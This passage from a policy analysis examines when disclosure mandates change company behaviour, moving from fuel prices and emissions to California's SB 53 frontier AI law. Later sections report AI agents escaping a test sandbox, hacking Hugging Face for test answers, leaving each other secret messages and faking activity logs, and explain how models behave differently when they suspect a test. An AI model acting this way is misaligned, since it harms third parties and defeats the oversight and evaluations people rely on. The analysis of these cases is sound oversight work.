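Taking information away from sellers does not always help buyers either. In Melbourne, five fuel chains subscribed to a private service that showed them every station's price every 15 to 30 minutes. The Australian competition authority thought this aided collusion, and one chain, Coles, left the service in 2016 as part of a settlement. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition then softened. Coles could no longer see rivals' prices in detail, which in effect committed it to its own price,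 and margins rose. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore puts the rise at 50 per cent.

Governments are still adjusting their fuel-price rules. By early 2026 German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, which made the apps less useful. A reform that April was meant to reduce sudden price rises. Early results in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) suggest that the reform made searching easier but raised average margins, though the study covers only the two weeks before and the two weeks after it. Austria publishes prices for only the cheaper half of its stations, so a station has to compete on price to be listed.

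### Comparing emissions with rivals

Rivals can also learn from each other's disclosures in ways that benefit the public. Since 2010, thousands of American industrial plants have had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the EPA, often boiler by boiler. The plants that reported for 2010 accounted for about half of all US emissions. The EPA first published the data in January 2012.

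Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these American plants with Canadian ones, which had published their emissions since 2004. After the American plants began publishing theirs, their emissions fell by 7.9 per cent relative to those of the Canadian plants. The companies did not achieve this simply by producing less or moving work abroad, and those reporting for the first time invested more.

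Tomar argues that the cause was benchmarking, in which managers judge their own plant against its peers' figures. The spread of emissions among plants in the same industry narrowed by 20 to 31 per cent. Plants that had emitted more per unit of output than their peers later made larger cuts. Plants also came to share more industrial processes with their cleaner peers and fewer with the dirtier ones. Cuts were also larger at plants whose owners often looked up their rivals' financial information.

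Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, but if it did, a plant's standing among its peers in figures the EPA had not yet released should also predict its later cuts. Tomar found that only its standing in figures that were already public predicted them.

Fear of legislation seems to have given managers a reason to act. The effect was stronger where a state's senators favoured action on climate change, and Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can a Greenhouse Gas Disclosure Rule Lead to Emissions Reductions?* (2023), he cautions that the study covers only 2010 to 2013, when investors were less interested in the subject than they later became. Circuit-board makers may likewise have cut toxic releases to head off stricter laws, according to Bui and Helgeson.

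Emissions did not change significantly while plants reported only to the EPA. The evidence for this is weaker than for the later fall in emissions, because Tomar had to estimate emissions for 2008 and 2009. In Ontario, by contrast, deaths after bypass surgery fell while hospitals received confidential reports. One possible reason for the difference is that a confidential report can show a hospital how it compares with others, whereas a plant that sends figures to the EPA learns nothing about its peers.

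The emissions figures share a weakness with the Toxics Release Inventory, since plants certify their own reports and the EPA had taken no enforcement action by the time of the study. Some of the fall may come from changes in how plants calculate emissions, although the extra investment suggests that much of it was real.

The programme may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of emitter (EPA, 2026). It then postponed the 2025 reports of about 8,200 emitters until October 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Some businesses asked the EPA to keep all or part of the programme, partly because it lets them show that their production is relatively clean (Beveridge & Diamond, *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*).

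### Published safety practice

The same reasoning applies to companies that publish how they test their products for danger. Suppose three AI developers spend ten, six and two weeks testing a new model, and each learns what the others do. The two quicker ones might find gaps in their own tests and move towards ten weeks, or the most careful one might decide that it is wasting eight weeks and move towards two. The spread would narrow in both cases, so an evaluator has to check whether standards rose as well as whether they converged. In Tomar's study the plants moved towards their cleaner peers, but they faced a possible climate law. Developers who expect no such law have less reason to copy the most careful company.

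Publication might also help developers restrain each other. Each might be willing to test for ten weeks if the others did too, but a developer that secretly cuts its testing can release early and win customers until the others notice. Concrete makers colluding on prices face the same problem, and in both cases faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain. Buyers get cheaper concrete if the collusion breaks down, whereas a breakdown in restraint over safety may lead every developer to test less.

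Overgaard and Møllgaard distinguish communication about future plans, which helps rivals settle on a common approach, from information about past conduct, which lets them check that everyone is following it. A published safety policy describes a developer's plans. To learn whether a rival had kept to its policy, a developer would need test results or incident reports it could trust, just as the concrete makers needed invoices.

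Competition law mainly covers what companies agree or share among themselves, so a developer that publishes information because a statute requires it faces less legal risk than one that shares the same facts privately with rivals. Overgaard and Møllgaard suggest that officials ask whether information reaches buyers and possible new competitors as well as existing sellers, and whether it concerns the past or the future. They note that an industry average is enough for a company to benchmark itself against, and helps rivals coordinate less than figures for each company would. But an average would not let developers check on one another.

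Private exchanges of information can be illegal even without an agreement on prices. In 1992 the European Commission ruled against tractor makers in Britain that had shared detailed sales figures, a case that Overgaard and Møllgaard discuss under the heading "Information exchange IS collusion". Companies can also collude on quality. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

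Companies that agree to restrain themselves may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. Developers who agreed to delay releasing their models until all of them had finished testing could face a similar objection. They would not need such an agreement if a statute set the minimum amount of testing for everyone.

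## Asking what the mandate replaced: disclosure as political compromise

Most of the studies so far compare a disclosure mandate with no mandate at all. That comparison overstates the mandate's value if the legislature would otherwise have passed a stronger rule. If a reporting duty cuts injuries by 10 per cent but replaced a safety standard that would have cut them by 30 per cent, people are less safe than they would have been. Disclosure may have replaced a stronger rule in this way for frontier AI in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers, and a year later he signed a law that mostly requires disclosure.

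### Why legislatures choose disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure is popular for political reasons that have little to do with whether it works. A scandal or financial crisis puts legislators under pressure to act, and a disclosure law costs the state little and suits almost every ideology. Ben-Shahar writes in a summary of their book that companies would "rather disclose than be regulated". Because these laws offend few people, they often face no opposition, and some pass unanimously. If they are right, a legislature's choice of disclosure is weak evidence that disclosure suited the problem.

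Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure laws are hard to pass because the costs fall on a few organised companies with secrets to protect, while the benefits are spread thinly over consumers, investors and residents, who rarely organise. They call the laws that do pass "unlikely compromises". These laws usually pass in response to a crisis. Congress demanded clearer company accounts after the energy trader Enron collapsed in 2001, and the toxic release and mine safety rules both followed deadly accidents.

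The two accounts are compatible if companies judge a disclosure bill against what they expect to happen without it. A mine owner may fight a reporting duty when the alternative is no rule, and welcome it when the alternative is an inspector with the power to close the mine. Company support for a disclosure law can therefore be a sign that a stronger rule was close to passing. It can also come from companies that already disclose the information and want their rivals to do the same.

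### Displacing a stronger rule, or preparing one

Critics say disclosure displaces stronger rules, while defenders say it makes them easier to adopt later. The two claims need different evidence, and both could be true of the same law, which could prevent a strict rule one year and make one easier to write a few years later.

Displacement means that the legislature would have passed a stronger rule if disclosure had not been on offer. Signs of it would include:

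- a stronger bill that had enough votes until a disclosure version appeared
- companies that backed disclosure on condition that the other duties went
- officials who later cited the mandate as a reason to do nothing more
- a clause in the mandate that bars other rules.

Preparation means that a stronger rule arrives sooner, or is better designed, because of the mandate. The best evidence would be legislators relying on facts that companies had disclosed. A new rule might also reuse the definitions, staff and reporting channels that the mandate created. A disaster after the mandate might have produced the stronger rule anyway, so researchers would need to compare places that had the mandate with places that reacted to the same disaster without one.

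The history of company accounts offers some support for preparation. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt on the Securities Act of 1933, called the Act a "modest first installment of legislative controls". Business opposition had kept railway shares, and all shares already issued, outside the law. Fung and colleagues show that Congress and the SEC then extended the system for seventy years, usually after a scandal. For example, after a wave of mergers in the 1960s ended in falling share prices, Congress required bidders to disclose cash offers that would change the ownership of more than 10 per cent of a company's stock. Two years later it lowered the threshold to 5 per cent.

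But these later instalments mostly consisted of more disclosure, and some took decades. Congress gave the SEC authority over accounting standards in 1934, but the SEC left them to the accounting profession, and no authoritative body was setting standards until about forty years later. Until 1963, companies did not have to say which accounting methods they used. The surgical staplers are a clearer case of disclosure leading to stricter regulation, because the FDA moved them to a class with more oversight after outsiders learned of the hidden reports.

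### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would have required developers to be able to switch their models off and to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report, according to a digest of the bill on LegiPlex.

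In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even where the risk was low. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

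Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that under this approach the state trusts developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then get the means to check the developers' claims.

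### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to any "frontier developer", defined as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

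A large frontier developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved
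- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

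Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers to the authorities.

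Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

SB 53 goes further than a pure disclosure mandate in one respect, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the developer decides how demanding that framework is. If a promised test takes too long, the developer can drop it, publish the revised framework and explain why.

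### What legislators dropped

SB 53 was already milder than SB 1047, and legislators weakened it further to meet opponents' objections. The analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes, of which these are the most important:

| | Earlier version | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
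| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

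Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident so that some kinds count only if somebody is hurt. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The companies' letters partly support Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account. Anthropic, a frontier developer, backed SB 53 because the bill relied on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It added that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did, and that without such a law developers might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. The letter appears in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

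Yet some companies did object to disclosure. The same analysis includes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0, but the final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

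The trade groups also pointed out that the bill singled out large developers, although the governor's own experts had warned that small companies could build risky models. Newsom had made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test, so it did not resolve that complaint. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mainly in demanding less of developers, which suggests that the lighter requirements mattered more to its chances than the scope problem Newsom had stressed in his veto.

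### The case for the compromise

Ziosi and colleagues defend starting with disclosure as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. A disclosure law lets them act while collecting evidence for better rules. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer it. But they consider the law insufficient and want stronger outside assessment of models and fuller incident reports.

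Mistakes are also easier to correct. If a statute names a particular safety test and the test is obsolete within a year, developers have to keep running it until the legislature amends the law, whereas a developer can revise its own framework in weeks. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The state's costs are low too, with analysts expecting the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps a few million dollars a year.

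This argument works well for rules that turn out to be too strict or out of date, but it is weaker for rules that are too lax, because the public then bears the harm, which could be enormous for catastrophic risks. Disclosure can also cause harm itself, as it did in the mining villages of eastern Congo.

The best argument for SB 53 is that the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no law. Congress had not acted, and Newsom had rejected the stronger bill. Without a law, developers would have gone on publishing what they chose, and the legislature found that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. An essay in The Regulatory Review, replying to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that every regulation crowds out other policies, so critics of disclosure have to say what the alternative is. The closest alternative to a mandate may be voluntary disclosure. When Maricopa County,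 Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their hygiene grades, many did not.

### Moving beyond disclosure in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that went further than disclosure. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors.

On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). It cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. It also describes AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom gave officials until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to state law:

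- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the frameworks and reports that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control of the kind recently reported.

The last change matters because of the narrowing in 2025. If an agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company without injuring anyone, SB 53 generally requires the developer to report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The kill switch came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

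The officials' recommendations, published on 18 November, go beyond the questions Newsom asked. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the officials recommend that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and that independent bodies test models during training, development and deployment. They also recommend that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

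### Which claim fits California

SB 53 may have displaced a stronger version of the same bill, which included an audit requirement that legislators later removed. It did not displace SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. The stronger version might have become law, since a committee had approved it by 10 votes to 0 and Newsom had not objected to audits in his veto message. But its audits were not due until 2030, so removing them cannot have affected the incidents of 2026. The veto of SB 1047 might have affected them, because that bill's yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, though nobody knows whether an auditor would have caught the agents.

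SB 53 also bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state can still go further, and the governor was asking for more within a year of the law taking effect.

There is also some evidence that SB 53 helped prepare for stronger rules. Two of the four changes in the September order build directly on it, by adding checks to the documents it requires and widening its definition of an incident. The legislature also stated in the act that further legislation may be needed. But the order does not attribute the discovery of the hacking to SB 53's reports. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them. A crisis seems to have prompted the push for stronger rules, as it did with company accounts.

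Other jurisdictions may eventually provide a better test. New York has enacted a frontier AI law that also centres on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois has passed a similar one. The European Union combines disclosure with stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The most useful comparison would be with American states that had no disclosure law when the hacking came to light. If they adopt independent testing as quickly as California does, SB 53 probably did little to make that step easier.

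## Judging whether frontier AI meets the conditions

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, so there is now nearly a year of experience to compare with the other industries. Those industries suggest eight conditions under which a disclosure mandate is more likely to change what companies do. A missing condition is a reason to doubt that a mandate will work, but a mandate can work without meeting all eight. Massachusetts water suppliers improved although their customers could not switch, and the mine-safety filings seem to have reduced injuries although investors showed little interest in the routine tables.

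| Condition | Case that shows why it matters | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable measure that tracks the harm | Toxic releases: pounds are easy to compare but hide toxicity | Developers describe their own procedures, and models may behave differently when they suspect a test | Mostly unmet |
| Complete reports | Medical devices: late, missing and hidden reports | SB 53 did not cover the first known hacking incidents | Unmet |
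| Prominence | Mine safety: old records had more effect in SEC filings | The press covers evaluators' findings quickly, but incident reports to the state are confidential | Partly met |
| Users who can act | OSHA press releases: an effect only where unions were strong | Governments and staff have acted, while customers and the public have less reason or power to | Partly met |
| Capable and independent intermediaries | Credit ratings: bond issuers paid the agencies | Evaluators are capable, but developers control their access | Partly met |
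| Little room for gaming | Surgeons: some seem to have avoided the sickest patients | Developers write the commitments they must keep and can weaken them | Unmet |
| Companies able to improve | Sugary drinks: makers changed their recipes | Developers can tighten security but cannot guarantee how a model will behave | Partly met |
| Low risk of withdrawal or of a low common standard | Congo: buyers left. Danish concrete: rivals raised prices | Leaving is costly, but several developers have weakened promises to pause | Uncertain |

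### Frameworks instead of figures

A factory's entry in the Toxics Release Inventory is a number of pounds, so anyone can rank factories by it, even if the ranking is a poor guide to danger. Safety frameworks under SB 53 are harder to compare because they are written descriptions. One developer might promise extra safeguards once a model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen, while another might promise them once a model reaches a certain score on a biology test, and a reader cannot tell which promise is stricter.

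Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the act with a set of principles for governing AI and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This is a little unfair, because large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, although each developer chooses its own assessments.

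What readers learn from a written description also depends heavily on its wording. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version, which Anthropic had shown to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

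"Less than two" and "about two" both accurately describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When Los Angeles inspectors rounded restaurants' scores up to an A, researchers could detect it because scores bunched at 90. Generous wording in a single report leaves no such pattern, and outsiders learned of this instance only because METR had read both versions.

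### Models that suspect a test

Unlike food or water, an AI model may notice that it is being tested, which weakens the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" as one reason that examining a finished model is not enough. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that this awareness affects how models behave.

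Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test cases, evaluators will measure:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 per cent

If the model suspects a test in only a tenth of its real work, the true rate there is:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 10) = 9.1 per cent

The true rate would be nearly five times the published one, even though nobody at the company had tried to manipulate it. A developer could also make the problem harder to detect by training a model not to mention its suspicions.

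The invented rates of 1 and 10 per cent matter a lot here. A model may mention that it might be in a test and then behave as it otherwise would, in which case the measured rate is right. But a regulator who compares developers by their models' test scores might be comparing how well the models recognise tests.

### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. OpenAI then disclosed that its models were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, used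 it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerous deception by models, but not during an evaluation of this kind. That exclusion mattered because METR's investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

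Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, and the law did not cover those either. Mission Local reports that in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not made public, in which agents hijacked a German website. Outsiders therefore depend on voluntary disclosure, reporters and victims to learn about such incidents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Like a patient registry for medical devices, Hugging Face's records captured the harm whether or not the company responsible reported it. But if a model misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, only the developer has a record.

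It is also hard to tell whether developers meet the law's other requirements. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, had predicted this, pointing out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, tip-offs and suspicion.

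The confidential reports to the state are even harder to check. Developers need not send their summaries of internal risks every three months, because the statutory text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets them set "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. The annual incident summaries due from 2027 will be aggregated and anonymised, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. With so few companies reporting, a reader could not tell whether a total of three incidents came from one developer or three.

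*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report of November 2026, still defends SB 53 as a critical first step. But it treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also urges California to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report describes the law's aim as producing evidence for later policy, so it was a serious failure for the law to miss the most important incidents of the year.

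Supporters reply that the law can change. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed to cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Under this proposal, a developer might still not have to report an agent that escaped its test and reached the internet but left other companies' systems alone.

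### Who can act on what developers publish

Staff have put the most visible pressure on developers. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. The head of Anthropic's safeguards research left in February, and a researcher there publicly resigned over safety in September. Developers depend on a small number of skilled researchers, so losing them hurts. But staff know about the risks from their work without reading a public framework, so their pressure is not evidence that the mandate worked.

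Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that after late amendments, SB 53's protection for staff who report dangers covers only employees in critical safety roles. An engineer on another team who notices that a model has escaped its test environment may have to rely on other laws.

Governments have the most power to force a change, and they have begun to use it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack, and Newsom's September order asked for stronger rules. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Like the FDA officials who reclassified surgical staplers, these politicians acted after the facts became public, but in this case OpenAI and Hugging Face had published the facts voluntarily.

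Business customers can choose between several developers, so they have more freedom than a household with one water supplier. A company that buys coding agents has a direct interest in whether they follow instructions, but much less interest in preventing a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on others. In Los Angeles, diners who ignored a restaurant's C hygiene grade risked getting food poisoning themselves. When OpenAI's models escaped, the harm fell on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's customers. Customers may therefore reward reliable products without rewarding safe development.

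Investors may welcome news that alarms regulators. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A regulator might worry that risks were growing faster than anyone could manage them, while a shareholder might see a company pulling ahead of its rivals. Investors would have more reason to worry if they expected large fines or lawsuits, but the fines under SB 53 are small for companies of this size.

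The public mostly has to act through politicians and the press. A technical assessment can reach ordinary readers within hours, as when AP ran its story on the day METR published its findings. This coverage depends on an intermediary that can reduce a long document to a single finding. Incident reports that go only to the state cannot reach the public this way.

### Evaluators and the terms of their access

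The most important new intermediaries are evaluators who work inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore let outsiders see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

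OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have published their terms, Apollo Research in its account of the pilot and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. During the summer, OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face hack.

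| Evaluator and developer | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | OpenAI limits what they can see, but Apollo can explain those limits publicly |
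| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, after the hack | Events between 26 June and 13 July | The investigators agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response |

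These evaluators are clearly capable, and they have shown they will contradict the companies. METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic was still below its warning threshold, even though Anthropic controlled METR's access. METR has also influenced what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing part of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines anticipated in the revised review.

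The weak point is how little of the evidence outsiders can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts would be useful. Readers know METR's judgement and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

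Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is paying its own staff, which avoids the credit rating agencies' conflict of interest, but OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will say publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside management will see the findings about internal-only models.

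The investigation of the hack left a bigger gap because it covered only 18 days from late June. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Developers need to know both, but legislators especially need to know whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

Critics doubt that such arrangements amount to independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke its authority, and that its staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has acknowledged that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. NPR's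 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such testing requires less access than working inside a company, but Apollo Research argues that it could not have caught the hack of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

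Illinois has gone further than California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the state's law requires large developers to have independent audits, in addition to disclosures similar to those in California and New York. An auditor with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position than Transluce, which has to ask OpenAI for access. How much stronger will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

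### Lowering the bar

A large developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. If it commits to pausing when a model reaches a certain capability, it risks a fine for carrying on, but it can avoid that risk by committing only to "consider" a pause. The company may then record few violations because its framework is easier to obey, without becoming any safer.

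According to KQED, the AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute rates nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain dangers. Some of these changes may predate SB 53, and the law's threat of fines may not have caused any of them. Competition is at least as likely an explanation, since a developer that pauses alone can lose its lead. In Denmark, published prices seem to have helped concrete makers settle on a higher price. Published frameworks could similarly help developers settle on a lower standard of safety, because each can see that the others no longer promise to pause.

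The ban on false statements does not remove this problem. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a late amendment exempts statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes in a fast-moving field but also makes selective wording hard to punish. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would not even need the exemption, because it would be accurate.

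Withdrawal is less likely than it was in Congo, where most companies could replace their suppliers at little cost. A developer that wants to sell the most capable models has to train them, and three American states now have similar laws. But a developer could avoid some of the burden by moving risky activity into categories the law does not cover. For example, if a state excludes incidents during evaluations, a developer gains from running a dangerous experiment as an evaluation. OpenAI's requested amendment would partly close that gap.

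Developers can do a good deal to improve, such as isolating test systems from the internet and monitoring agents more closely. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the breakout. These steps are like a restaurant cleaning its kitchen. Making a model reliably stay within its instructions is more like redesigning a car, and nobody yet knows how to do it fully. If a developer disclosed that its models often broke out of their tests, its managers could strengthen containment even if they could not fix the cause.

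### Few companies and expert readers

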